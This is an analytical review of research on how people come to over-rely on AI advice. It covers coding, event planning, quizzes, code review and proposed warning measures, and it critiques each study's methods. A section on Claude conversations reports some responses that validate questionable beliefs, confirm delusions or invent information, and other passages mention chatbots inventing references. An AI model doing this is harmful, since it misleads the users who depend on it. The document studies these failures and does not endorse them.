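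The main test of the score used time pressure, which earlier studies had linked to greater reliance. Half of the developers had one hour for their task and half had four. The average score was significantly higher in the one-hour group (0.451) than in the four-hour group (0.308). The share of code that came from AI and the developers' own ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score is more sensitive than existing measures. But a much simpler measure in an appendix, the share of steps that involved AI, also differed between the groups (16.4% in the one-hour group and 9.7% in the four-hour group, p = 0.03). The estimated workflow may therefore add little when the aim is only to tell these groups apart.

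Handing work to an AI is different from failing to check the result. One developer might have an AI write an entire program and then test every part of it. Another might write nearly everything by hand but paste in one unchecked function that handles payments. The first has the higher offloading score, but the second is more likely to miss a serious error.

Any work done by hand lowers the score, including checking. If the developer in the example spends ten more steps testing the feature, the real workflow grows to 20 steps and the unaided one to 30, so the score falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Ten more steps spent adjusting colours would lower it by the same amount.

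Padmakumar and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 label how developers used each AI output. Direct reuse was more common in the one-hour group, at 25.6% of labelled interactions compared with 11.9%. GPT-5.2 was told to count an output as reused even if the developer verified it afterwards, so this difference does not show that the one-hour group checked less. Similarly, the "reject" label covers any output with no visible influence on later steps, whether the developer judged it wrong or never read it.

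Time pressure may also affect offloading differently from how readily people accept errors. It raised the offloading score here, but a 30-second limit in Shaw and Nave's second experiment hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice.

Afterwards, the developers answered ten questions about how their own program worked. Those with higher offloading scores tended to do slightly worse, but the correlation was only −0.145, which could easily be chance with 40 people. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out about 30% of the participants, who had fairly high offloading scores but good recall. That figure is hard to interpret, because the researchers left these people out for not fitting the trend. Some people evidently hand over a lot of work and still understand the result. Five people in the excluded group said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build,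 and one described going back and forth with it over the plan.

### Copying advice that people asked for

A simpler record is the finished text, which researchers can compare with what the AI wrote. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports studies in which participants planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. In the first study, 200 people could request a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people either to receive such plans for two of the events or to work alone.

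Colombatto and colleagues measured copying by cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more similar texts. When participants had requested the AI's plan, 53% of their own plans scored above 0.80, compared with 25% when the researchers supplied it unasked. Texts can score above 0.80 without matching word for word, although the researchers describe these plans as copied verbatim. Among plans by people who declined the advice and so never saw it, 5% also scored above 0.80.

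These findings suggest that people who seek advice are more likely to hand over the whole task. They may be keener to use advice in the first place, but this explains only part of the gap. In the first study, participants requested the plan for 81% of the events. Even if the people who declined it would never have copied it, giving it to everyone should have produced close copying in about 43% of cases (0.81 × 53%), well above the observed 25%.

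The studies differed in other ways that may account for the rest. In the second study, everyone planned one event alone before seeing any advice, the AI's plan always came as bullet points, and it lacked three important steps instead of one. A fair test of whether asking leads to copying would keep these conditions the same.

The missing steps were deliberate. The researchers removed them to see whether participants would notice the gap:

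| | With the AI's plan | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: plans that included the missing step | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Study 2: missing steps that participants included | 17.9% | 24.7% |
| Study 1: completeness of the plan | 55.0% | 27.4% |
| Study 2: completeness of the plan | 55.5% | 43.5% |

Colombatto and colleagues call the first two rows "response verification" and conclude that people did not check the AI's plan thoroughly. The random assignment in the second study shows that seeing the plan made people less likely to include the steps it left out. But these are omission errors, and a person can carefully check every step on a list without thinking of one that isn't there. People working alone also left out about three quarters of these steps, so most of the omissions in the second study would probably have occurred without the AI.

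Copying also brought a large benefit, because plans were more complete with the AI's help and the researchers had promised $10 for the most complete plan for each event. Someone who submitted the AI's plan nearly unchanged because they judged it better than their own may have made a good decision.

Confidence partly explains who asks for help. In the first study, people requested the AI's plan more often when they had little confidence in their own planning and a lot in the AI's. In the second, seeing the plan raised their confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues also report that it raised people's confidence in themselves, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment for earlier ratings, average self-confidence was almost identical with and without the plan (p = 0.999). When people saw the plan, their ratings before the task predicted their ratings after it slightly less well. This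 could happen if less confident people gained confidence while more confident people lost some.

### Real conversations with Claude

Deployed systems provide far larger records, from people with their own reasons for asking. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

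Since a conversation seldom reveals a person's values or what they did next, the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI validates questionable beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or invents information |
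| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe ratings, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe ratings on any of the scales were more common and varied strongly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle received one, as did about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

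In some of these conversations, people seem to take advice with very little scrutiny. The researchers describe people who asked what to write to a romantic partner, accepted the AI's wording with little or no change, and came back for the next message, sometimes more than 100 times. Users seldom pushed back. But the ratings do not measure over-reliance as earlier sections define it, because they do not compare the AI's advice with what the person could have done alone. A message that someone sends unchanged may also be exactly what they wanted to say. Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to an AI is not always a problem.

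They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user returning to say that they regretted sending a message the AI had drafted. They found signs that distorted beliefs had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because many people would never return to report a regret. That would be right if the model wrongly flagged very few conversations. But an error rate of one conversation in 2,000 would produce a figure of 0.05% from errors alone.

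More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale of "none", "mild", "moderate" and "severe". This test is too lenient to settle the question, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

To study trends, the researchers used a different set of conversations, on which users had submitted feedback. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to become more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. This may mean people were deferring to Claude more. But the kinds of people who send feedback may also have changed, as the researchers note, and the models certainly did. Users gave the conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that tracked only satisfaction would not have seen a problem.

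### Students who could ask ChatGPT during a quiz

*Do Students Rely on AI?*, by Zheng, Hao and colleagues, is a much smaller field study, but teaching assistants graded the students' final answers, which the Claude data lack. It examined 315 conversations that 182 university students had with ChatGPT in autumn 2023, each about one quiz question in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics or public health. The study used another model, GPT-4o, to assess whether ChatGPT had been right, whether its reply was relevant and whether the student had followed it.

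The table combines their twelve categories into eight:

| | ChatGPT right (259) | ChatGPT wrong (56) |
|---|---|---|
| Student followed it and answered correctly | 66 | 17 |
| Student followed it and answered incorrectly | 67 | 13 |
| Student did not follow it and answered correctly | 41 | 9 |
| Student did not follow it and answered incorrectly | 85 | 17 |

Students followed ChatGPT's advice in 133 of the 259 conversations where it was right (51%) and in 30 of the 56 where it was wrong (54%). The similar rates suggest that they could not tell right advice from wrong.

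Zheng and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that students "did not over-rely on AI" and thought critically about the problems. They point out that more students failed after ignoring correct, relevant advice (46) than after following wrong advice (13). But ChatGPT was right far more often than it was wrong, so students had more chances to make the first mistake. They made it in 46 of the 212 conversations where it was possible (22%) and made the second in 13 of 56 (23%), so the two were about equally common. Ignoring correct advice and then giving a wrong answer is also poor evidence of critical thinking.

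The labels may not be accurate enough to support either conclusion. Of the 30 students labelled as having followed wrong advice, 17 answered correctly. Some may have followed the sound part of a reply that was wrong elsewhere, but GPT-4o may also have misjudged the reply or what the student did with it. The researchers report more than 85% agreement with human labels, but they labelled only 30 conversations by hand and used a few of those as examples for the model. These judgements are difficult for people too. In one example in the paper, ChatGPT gives a correct formula and the student puts in the wrong number. The paper classes this as following the advice, but the explanation beside it describes the student as not following it.

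Zheng and colleagues also trained models to predict whether students would follow ChatGPT. The best were right 78% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing "followed". Students were more likely to follow ChatGPT if their prompts closely resembled the quiz question, which might suggest that they wanted a ready answer. But they were also more likely to follow it if they spent longer on the conversation, so a short conversation would have been a poor sign of uncritical acceptance. The models were not trained to distinguish students who would accept an error from those who would accept a correct answer.

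### What chat logs leave out

The studies differ in how much they reveal about the two facts that matter most for over-reliance, which are whether the AI was right and whether the person checked:

| Study | How the researchers knew whether the AI was right | Checking outside the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | They planted the errors | Partly visible, through activity on the task page and switches away from the chat |
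| Padmakumar and colleagues | They did not score the AI's answers | Visible if it happened on the recorded computer |
| Colombatto and colleagues | They removed steps from the AI's plan | Not recorded |
| Sharma and colleagues | A model judged from the conversation | Not recorded |
| Zheng and colleagues | A model judged from the conversation | Not recorded |

Much of the checking people do does not appear in the conversation. They may search the web, look in a textbook, run the code, ask a colleague or work the answer out themselves. The students in the quiz study took about two minutes on average between ChatGPT's last message and submitting an answer. They could have spent that time checking its reasoning, doing the calculation it suggested or doing something unrelated.

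Chat logs miss the checking that users do elsewhere, so they understate how much users check and can show false trends. Suppose 10 of 100 users question a chatbot's answers in the chat and 30 others check them elsewhere. The log shows 10% of users checking, but the true figure is 40%. If five of the ten switch to checking with a search engine, the logged figure falls to 5% while the true figure stays at 40%. Logs can also show a false increase. If a chatbot invites follow-up questions, users may ask more of them without becoming more likely to notice an error.

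A model that reads the conversation can catch some errors, such as a reply that contradicts itself. It has much less evidence for judging a reply about a rash or a colleague when it has only the user's description. If it makes the same factual mistake as the chatbot, it will record an error as a correct answer. Researchers can reduce this problem by having experts verify a random sample of answers, but they will need a large sample if errors are rare.

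Fuller recordings would capture more of the checking people do outside the chat, but like the life-support experiments, they would not show whether people took in what they opened. They would reveal a decline in checking only if they covered the same people over time. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately to protect privacy, so their data cannot show whether any one person's habits changed.

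## How reliance changes over weeks and months

If people gradually stop examining AI advice, researchers should be able to see it by observing them for long enough. To show that over-reliance develops in this way, a study needs four things:

- **The same people throughout.** Otherwise an average can change because the group has changed.
- **Repeated measures of checking.** Trust and frequency of use can both rise while people check as much as before.
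- **Comparable tasks.** People may check less because their work has become easier.
- **A fixed or known AI error rate.** If the AI has improved, people may have good reason to check less.

Dropout can lower the average rate at which users check a chatbot's answers even if nobody changes their behaviour, and this effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose 20 careful users check 80% of the answers and 20 others check 40%, for an average of 60%. If ten of the careful users drop out, the average falls to 53%.

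The last requirement is hard to meet outside the laboratory because companies keep replacing their models. Even a study that met all four requirements would need a comparison group, such as people who start using AI later, to show that AI caused the decline.

### Students and staff over six months

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute of technology three times in about six months. Some participants left between surveys and others joined.

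| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Use AI daily | 52.4% | 63.8% | 95.7% |
| Use AI for difficult problems | 52.4% | 52.8% | 73.9% |
| Confident of solving difficult problems alone | 90.0% | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Confident of checking answers to difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |

At first sight, these people handed more of their difficult problems to AI while becoming less able to check the results. Hümmer and colleagues call this a "verification paradox" and warn that skills may be eroding.

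The figures are too weak to support that warning. The researchers compare percentages for whole waves, not each person's answers over time, and the waves differed in other ways. For example, students made up 43% of the first wave and 61% of the third. The limitations section lists 80 participants, the sum of the three waves, which would be correct only if nobody took part twice.

The samples are also small. Confidence fell from roughly 18 of 21 people in the first wave to 15 of 22 in the third, after rising in the second. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests. If the first and third waves are treated as separate groups, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.28 for the fall in confidence and 0.21 for the rise in AI use on difficult problems, so both changes could easily be due to chance. A test that matched each person's answers across waves might be more sensitive.

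Even a real fall in confidence would not show that people checked less. Someone can feel able to check an answer and never do it, or feel unsure and look everything up. Confidence might also fall to a more realistic level because people have discovered how hard some AI errors are to spot.

Some of the other answers suggest more checking. The share of participants who used AI to check whether something was correct rose from 52.4% to 69.6%, though they may have had it check their own work. The share who usually approached hard problems by thinking first, then searching the web, then asking ChatGPT rose from 14.3% to 39.1%. A web search gives people something to compare with ChatGPT's answer, but the survey had no question about whether they compared the two.

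Each wave also included the same four mathematics problems, which makes the tasks comparable. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 75.0%, 76.1% and 72.3%. On the hardest problem, which asked for the most profitable plan under several constraints, the share of participants who consulted ChatGPT rose from 41.2% to 63.6%. The share who said they could prove their answer correct rose too, from 66.7% to 80.0%. This is the opposite of what happened with the general question about difficult problems. Accuracy on the hardest problem stayed close to 50%. (One summary table gives 13.0% for the third wave, but 11 of 23 answers were right, which is 47.8%.)

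Participants' confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether their answers were right. But the researchers scored the participants' answers, not ChatGPT's, so the results don't show how often people accepted an error from ChatGPT.

### Legal decisions, logistics and chess

In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Kahr and colleagues asked participants to estimate prison terms for 20 criminal cases, first without advice from an AI and then with it. The AI had either high or low accuracy, and its explanations were either human-like or not. The researchers chose the AI's accuracy and gave the same people similar tasks throughout, but they measured trust rather than whether participants checked the advice.

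De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, summarises this experiment and a follow-up. Trust changed over the sequence of cases, depending on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and when errors occurred. So people responded to how well the AI performed, which we would not expect if they were simply becoming more dependent on it. However, twenty cases are far fewer than a professional handles in several months.

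Kahr and colleagues also ran a field study of logistics professionals who used an AI planning system. According to de Jong, these experts came to trust the system over time even though they knew it was imperfect. Their trust also depended on whether the system was transparent and consistent, and on their own values.

This growth in trust need not mean that people are becoming careless. An expert who knows where a planning system goes wrong can check those parts and trust the rest. In the life-support experiments, too, trust rose while checking held steady. De Jong adds that such studies examine whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason well without it.

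In *Who Benefits from AI?*, a much larger study, Riedl and Bogert (2024) examined what people learn from AI. They analysed 403,010 games that 52,251 people played against chess programs on the website Lichess over more than five years. After a game, players can ask an AI to show how much each move gained or lost and which move would have been best. They included up to 50 games per player, and players who reached 50 took 53 days on average to play them.

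Players requested this feedback for 15% of games. They were about twice as likely to request it after a win (21%) as after a loss (11%), although losses seem to offer more to learn from. Riedl and Bogert compared past feedback with the accuracy of later moves, which averaged 88 out of a maximum of 100. Each loss a player had analysed was associated with a 0.05-point gain in accuracy, and each analysed win with a fall of the same size.

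Motivated players may both analyse more losses and improve faster for other reasons. When Riedl and Bogert adjusted for this, they found no average effect of feedback on performance, whether it followed wins or losses. They conclude that motivated players would have improved just as much without the feedback.

The adjustment is open to doubt. It relies partly on when each player first used the feature, which the researchers treat as the moment the player learned it existed. But keen players probably try such a feature sooner, so the timing may itself reflect motivation. The estimates of learning also come from only 8,304 of the players.

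There is no sign here that regular use of AI made people worse at chess. But the AI gave its feedback after the game, so players still had to choose every move themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot for an answer before thinking about the question gets much less practice.

Riedl and Bogert's chess study did not measure how deeply players engaged with feedback, and the difference between analysing wins and losses disappeared after the adjustment. De Jong therefore goes too far in describing the study as showing that the way people engaged with feedback determined whether they improved or stagnated. The study is more useful for interpreting comparisons between heavy and light users of AI. People choose how much to use AI, so a difference in how carefully the two groups check its advice may have existed before either group started using it.

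### Whether people who trust AI check less

If checking declines because trust grows, we might expect people who trust a chatbot more to check it less. Pyae (2026) tested this in *Verification Without Distrust*, a survey of 153 chatbot users, two thirds of whom used one daily. On a five-point scale, about 67% agreed that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it, and 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers.

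The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Pyae concludes that checking is a routine, like proofreading, that people follow whether or not they distrust the chatbot. One participant said they usually trusted the replies after giving the chatbot all the necessary data, but always checked them.

The result is sensitive to five participants who gave the same rating to all ten statements, which suggests that they were not reading them. Without these five, the correlation was −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. That is still not statistically significant, but it is consistent with a modest tendency to check less when trust is higher.

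Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, and noisy measures make a real correlation look weaker. If each question had a reliability of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, a true correlation of −0.25 would appear as about −0.15. Pyae therefore claims only to have ruled out a moderate or strong negative relationship.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who expressed more trust in an AI system and more willingness to rely on it followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. They also used the underlying evidence less, though this relationship was weaker. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

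The two findings may be compatible. Pyae asked about chatbots in general, while participants in the other study were asked about one system they had just used. People may have a usual level of checking but check more when a particular answer looks doubtful. Pyae's participants often mentioned specific reasons for doubt, such as mathematical mistakes and invented references. When asked what they always verify, 68.0% chose factual content and 36.6% chose creative ideas, so their checking was at least somewhat selective.

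Neither study followed people over time, and a comparison between people can hide a change within each person. Careful people may check a chatbot often, find it reliable and end up trusting it more than careless people do. Each person could still check less every month as their trust grows. A survey taken on one day might then show no correlation between trust and checking, or a positive one.

Self-reports also have limits. Double-checking can mean anything from opening a source to rereading the answer, and people may overstate how often they do it because they consider it responsible. In the video experiment described earlier, participants who asked the assistant went on to check its answer against the video in at most 16% of cases. The tasks and the people were different, but the contrast with the 67% who say they double-check is a reason not to take that figure literally.

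Surveys are better for learning why people check. Pyae asked participants what would make them confident enough not to double-check, and the most common answer was sources. Reading a source the chatbot supplies is a form of checking, so some of these people apparently wanted checking to be easier, not unnecessary.

### A company that doubled its output

Some of the most detailed long-term records of checking come from software development. Programmers submit proposed changes, called pull requests, and the system logs whether a colleague approves or comments on each one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied these logs for 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026.

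In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer. Developers submitted 21.2 changes a month on average in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The increase was about the same among the 246 developers who were active in both periods, so it did not come from new staff. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

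The share of changes reviewed by at least one colleague fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so these percentages alone don't show whether reviewers put in less effort. The estimates below combine the percentages with the growth in the number of changes, and assume that the earlier percentages still held in early 2025.

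| For every 100 changes in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A colleague approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No colleague reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more changes in total than before. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. Reviewers seem to have spread their attention over far more code rather than reduced it. But a silent approval is hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have read the code closely and found nothing wrong.

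There is also little sign that reviewers especially trusted AI-written changes. He et al. compared these with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer from the first review to completion. Workload and company policy probably explain more of the decline. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through automated review and approval, so colleagues were not expected to do some of the missing reviews.

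### Why a stable revert rate proves little

Developers can revert, or undo, a change that causes trouble. The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly during the study, even as human review became less common. The lower share of reverts does not prove that the missing reviews would have caught nothing important.

Let e be the share of changes with a serious error, s the share of those errors that review catches, and v the chance that someone later finds a missed error and reverts the change. The revert rate is then

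R = e × (1 − s) × v

Suppose that 5% of changes contain a serious error, review catches 40% of these errors, and developers later revert half of the rest. The revert rate is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5%. Review then becomes less thorough and catches only 20%. The revert rate could stay at 1.5% for two very different reasons:

| | Errors in submitted changes (e) | Caught in review (s) | Later reverted (v) | Revert rate | Errors left in the product |
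|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5% | 40% | 50% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| AI makes fewer errors | 3.75% | 20% | 50% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Developers notice fewer errors | 5% | 20% | 37.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

In the second row, better AI has made up for weaker review. In the third, more errors remain in the product because developers find fewer of them. They may find fewer because they now read less of the code.

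Developers can also repair an error with a new change instead of reverting the old one. After they adopted AI, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes addressed old bugs that developers finally had time for or new ones that AI introduced. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next one or two weeks, which is mildly reassuring. The researchers found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they could not rule out other problems, such as undetected defects or code that is harder to maintain.

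The pattern extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Throughout the period, a person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

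The number of comments fell much more. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on the remaining changes. Tracking only the share of these remaining changes that had a review would not have revealed the decline. Comments per line are an imperfect measure too, since AI may use more lines to do the same job, and some changes with no trace of AI may still contain AI-written code.

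None of the repeated-use studies meets all four requirements:

| | Same people | Repeated measures of checking | Comparable tasks | AI error rate fixed or known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hümmer and colleagues | Partly | No, only confidence in checking | Yes, for the four mathematics problems | No |
| Kahr and colleagues, legal cases | Yes | No, only trust and reliance | Yes | Yes |
| Riedl and Bogert | Yes | No, the AI's feedback came after the game | Mostly | Roughly, since the AI was far stronger than any player |
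| He and colleagues | Partly | Yes, reviews and comments | No, changes became larger | No |

### Four explanations for a decline in checking

Suppose a better study did find that people check AI advice less than they did six months earlier. At least four explanations would be possible, and they predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | What has changed | What researchers would expect to see |
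|---|---|---|
| Better AI | The AI makes fewer errors | People check more again when they learn that the AI has become less accurate |
| More efficient checking | People know where errors tend to be | They take fewer steps but catch as many errors of the same difficulty |
| Habit | People accept answers without considering whether to check | They catch errors when told to look for them, but seldom otherwise |
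| Lost skill | People are less able to recognise errors | They catch fewer errors than before, even when told to look and given plenty of time |

A decline in checking can be harmless if the AI has improved or people have learned to check more efficiently. The developer study spans three major model releases, so some of the review that developers stopped doing may no longer have been worth the time. The life-support experiments are the clearest example of more efficient checking, because people learned which readings they could skip.

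It is plausible that people come to rely on AI advice out of habit, but there is little direct evidence of this over months. De Jong suggests that even prompts designed to make people reflect on AI advice may stop working if people see them so often that they learn to respond without thinking. That argument draws on research showing that people learn to dismiss computer warnings, not on a long-term study of AI advice.

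The evidence for lost skill is also thin. Hümmer and colleagues found that fewer people felt able to solve difficult problems alone in the third wave, but they did not test participants without AI. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to give the same people comparable problems before and after months of AI use, without AI both times. They would also need a comparison group that used AI less, since people can lose a skill for other reasons.

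The definition of critical engagement counts only errors within a person's ability, so it can miss growing reliance caused by lost skill. Someone who can no longer recognise a certain kind of error may examine every answer as well as they can and still accept more errors than they did a year ago. By that definition, their engagement has not declined, although they now depend more on the AI being right.

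These causes can also lead to one another. A person may start checking less because the AI has improved, continue to check less when it no longer makes sense, and become worse at spotting errors from lack of practice. Measuring only how often this person checks would show one continuous decline, even though the first part was sensible.

Each explanation also calls for a different response. Someone who has lost the skill needs practice more than a reminder. Neither would help much if a reviewer has twice as many changes to read in the same amount of time.

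## Detecting a decline in checking before errors are accepted

A person may start checking AI advice too little for the task months before they accept an error that matters. To warn them when this over-reliance begins, an employer or chatbot designer would need a measure that detects the decline in checking itself. Researchers have several candidate measures but have not validated any of them over months of real work.

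Few studies look at the steps before the final answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification and reliance. All 18 studies in its summary table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. The paper also distinguishes trying to verify an answer from succeeding in exposing the error, a difference that a count of checks doesn't capture.

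### Four tests for an early indicator

A measure would have to pass four tests to be useful as an early indicator:

1. It changes before the person accepts errors.
2. It predicts the same person's later failures on new tasks.
3. It separates neglect from efficient checking.
4. Empty clicks cannot satisfy it.

Since wrong advice may be rare, the measure has to pick up something about how a person handles correct advice.

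Predicting when a person will fail is harder than telling careful people from careless ones. One colleague may always check more than another, and a measure that ranks them correctly could still miss a decline in either. The measure also has to predict failures on new tasks, because people who learn to check one kind of answer may still trust other kinds.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that little verification combined with high reliance may signal over-reliance even when the usual measures look fine. This is a sensible reason to record whether people check answers, but someone who has learned which answers are safe to accept would show the same pattern. To distinguish the two, researchers need to know which checks the person has dropped and whether they still catch errors.

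People can easily click without checking once they know their clicks are being counted. Checks made in good faith can also be of little use. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, researchers asked participants whether they had checked what an AI told them while they were stuck. One said that, because of time constraints, they had tried a different AI model, but "it kept giving similar answers". If two models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

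Asking one AI to check another can still sometimes be useful. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for job tests in which candidates may use an AI assistant. In its trial runs, a model given a faulty draft along with its source corrected every error in all 15 runs. The student's second model may have had nothing comparable to check against. A log that recorded only "consulted another model" would not distinguish these cases.

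### Seven candidates

The table lists measures that researchers have used or could adapt, with the main way each can mislead.

| Measure | What it can detect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary sources opened | Skipped checks | People can open a source without taking it in, and often nobody knows which sources are necessary |
| Slowing down when evidence conflicts with advice | Whether the person noticed the conflict | The delay can be tiny, and difficult cases slow people down anyway |
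| Recall of that evidence | Whether the person took in what they opened | People forget, and those who expect a quiz study harder |
| Own attempt before consulting the AI | Whether the person still thinks about the question first | A token guess counts as an attempt, and skipping the attempt can be sensible |
| Edits after pasting | Text passed on unchanged | Good text needs no edits, and changes of wording can leave every error in place |
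| Confidence against accuracy | People who are surer than their results justify | It takes many scored answers, and confidence may reflect an AI that is usually right |
| Willingness to say "I don't know" | Loss of awareness of what one doesn't know | It also falls when the AI supplies good answers |

Time spent on a decision is an attractive sign of checking because software can record it without interrupting people. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose again. They spent about 54% as long on the second choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. The display had a larger effect, with a written explanation making people take four times as long as no explanation. A change in the interface could therefore easily hide a change in how much a person checks.

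The delay may also be very short in professional work. *World of ScoreCraft* (2025) reports on sleep technologists who classified short stretches of overnight recordings with AI recommendations. They spent 0.1 to 0.3 seconds longer on a stretch when the recommendation was wrong. If one person's times have a standard deviation of one second, a delay of 0.3 seconds reaches twice its standard error after about 44 wrong recommendations, and a delay of 0.1 seconds after about 400. Some of the delay may also come from difficulty rather than checking, because an AI is more likely to be wrong on recordings that people find hard too.

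A more basic problem with using this measure as a warning is that, in the life-support experiments, people who later missed the error spent as long on each reading as everyone else until the error appeared. Researchers might get around this by planting conflicts without errors, such as a correct statement that looks wrong until the reader opens the source. Someone who still reads attentively should pause at it. This method would never give anyone false information, but it is only an idea.

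Recall questions work when the advice is right, and they are harder to pass just by clicking. In a related method, Peh and colleagues switch the AI off after candidates submit their work and ask short questions about it. An answer counts as right if it correctly describes the work, even if the work itself is wrong, so the score measures whether candidates know what they submitted separately from whether it is correct. They cite an earlier study in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code passed every test.

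Questions about the source would show whether someone has checked an AI's answer better than questions about the answer itself. A person can read a summary of a contract closely and remember all of it without ever opening the contract. After someone accepts the statement that a contract runs for three years, for example, the software could ask which clause sets the term. The questions would have to be infrequent and cover unpredictable details so that people couldn't prepare for them.

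The attempt a person makes before consulting the AI can also change while the advice is right. The quality of the attempt matters more than whether the person made one, since anyone can type a guess to get past a required box. Scoring the attempts also shows researchers how well the person does unaided. Recall and scored attempts are the most promising of the seven measures for this reason, but both take people time and neither has been tested as a predictor of later errors.

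Editing is easier to record than checking. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes similarity scores that compare AI suggestions with the text a person finally writes. These scores measure how much the AI shaped the text, but a writer may leave a sentence unchanged because they verified it. In the chatbot recordings described earlier, unedited pasting was associated with more planted errors in one of three tasks, which is too little evidence to treat it as a general warning sign.

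Measuring the gap between one person's confidence and accuracy takes many scored answers. If someone's average confidence is 85% and their true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of their measured accuracy after 20 answers is about 10 percentage points, so a measured 15-point gap could still be mostly noise. Willingness to say "I don't know" can be measured without an answer key, but in the film-question experiments it fell sharply as soon as AI advice was available. A monitor would therefore have to compare each person's willingness with their own earlier willingness when using AI, preferably on questions that the AI can't answer either.

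### Asking people how much they trust the AI

A simpler approach is to ask people how much they trust the system and see whether their ratings predict what they do next. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried this with 60 people who answered science questions and 20 doctors who made diagnoses from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

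Srinivasan and Thomason compared each trust rating with the person's behaviour on the next problem, using only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Across the three experimental settings, the correlation between trust and the share of wrong advice accepted ranged from 0.50 to 0.78.

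These correlations make trust look like a better predictor of an individual's behaviour than it is. The researchers grouped all the cases by trust rating, calculated the share of wrong advice accepted at each rating and correlated those shares with the ratings. Averaging in this way removes most of the variation between individual decisions. When their trust was high, the doctors still rejected 74% of the wrong diagnoses, so warning them every time would usually be unnecessary.

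The analysis also pools different people. If some participants trust AI a lot and follow it readily throughout, high trust will correlate with accepting errors even if nobody's behaviour changes. Anyone using trust as an early indicator would want to know whether a person accepts more errors after their own trust has risen. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which people seldom do at work, so they had an unusually firm basis for their trust ratings.

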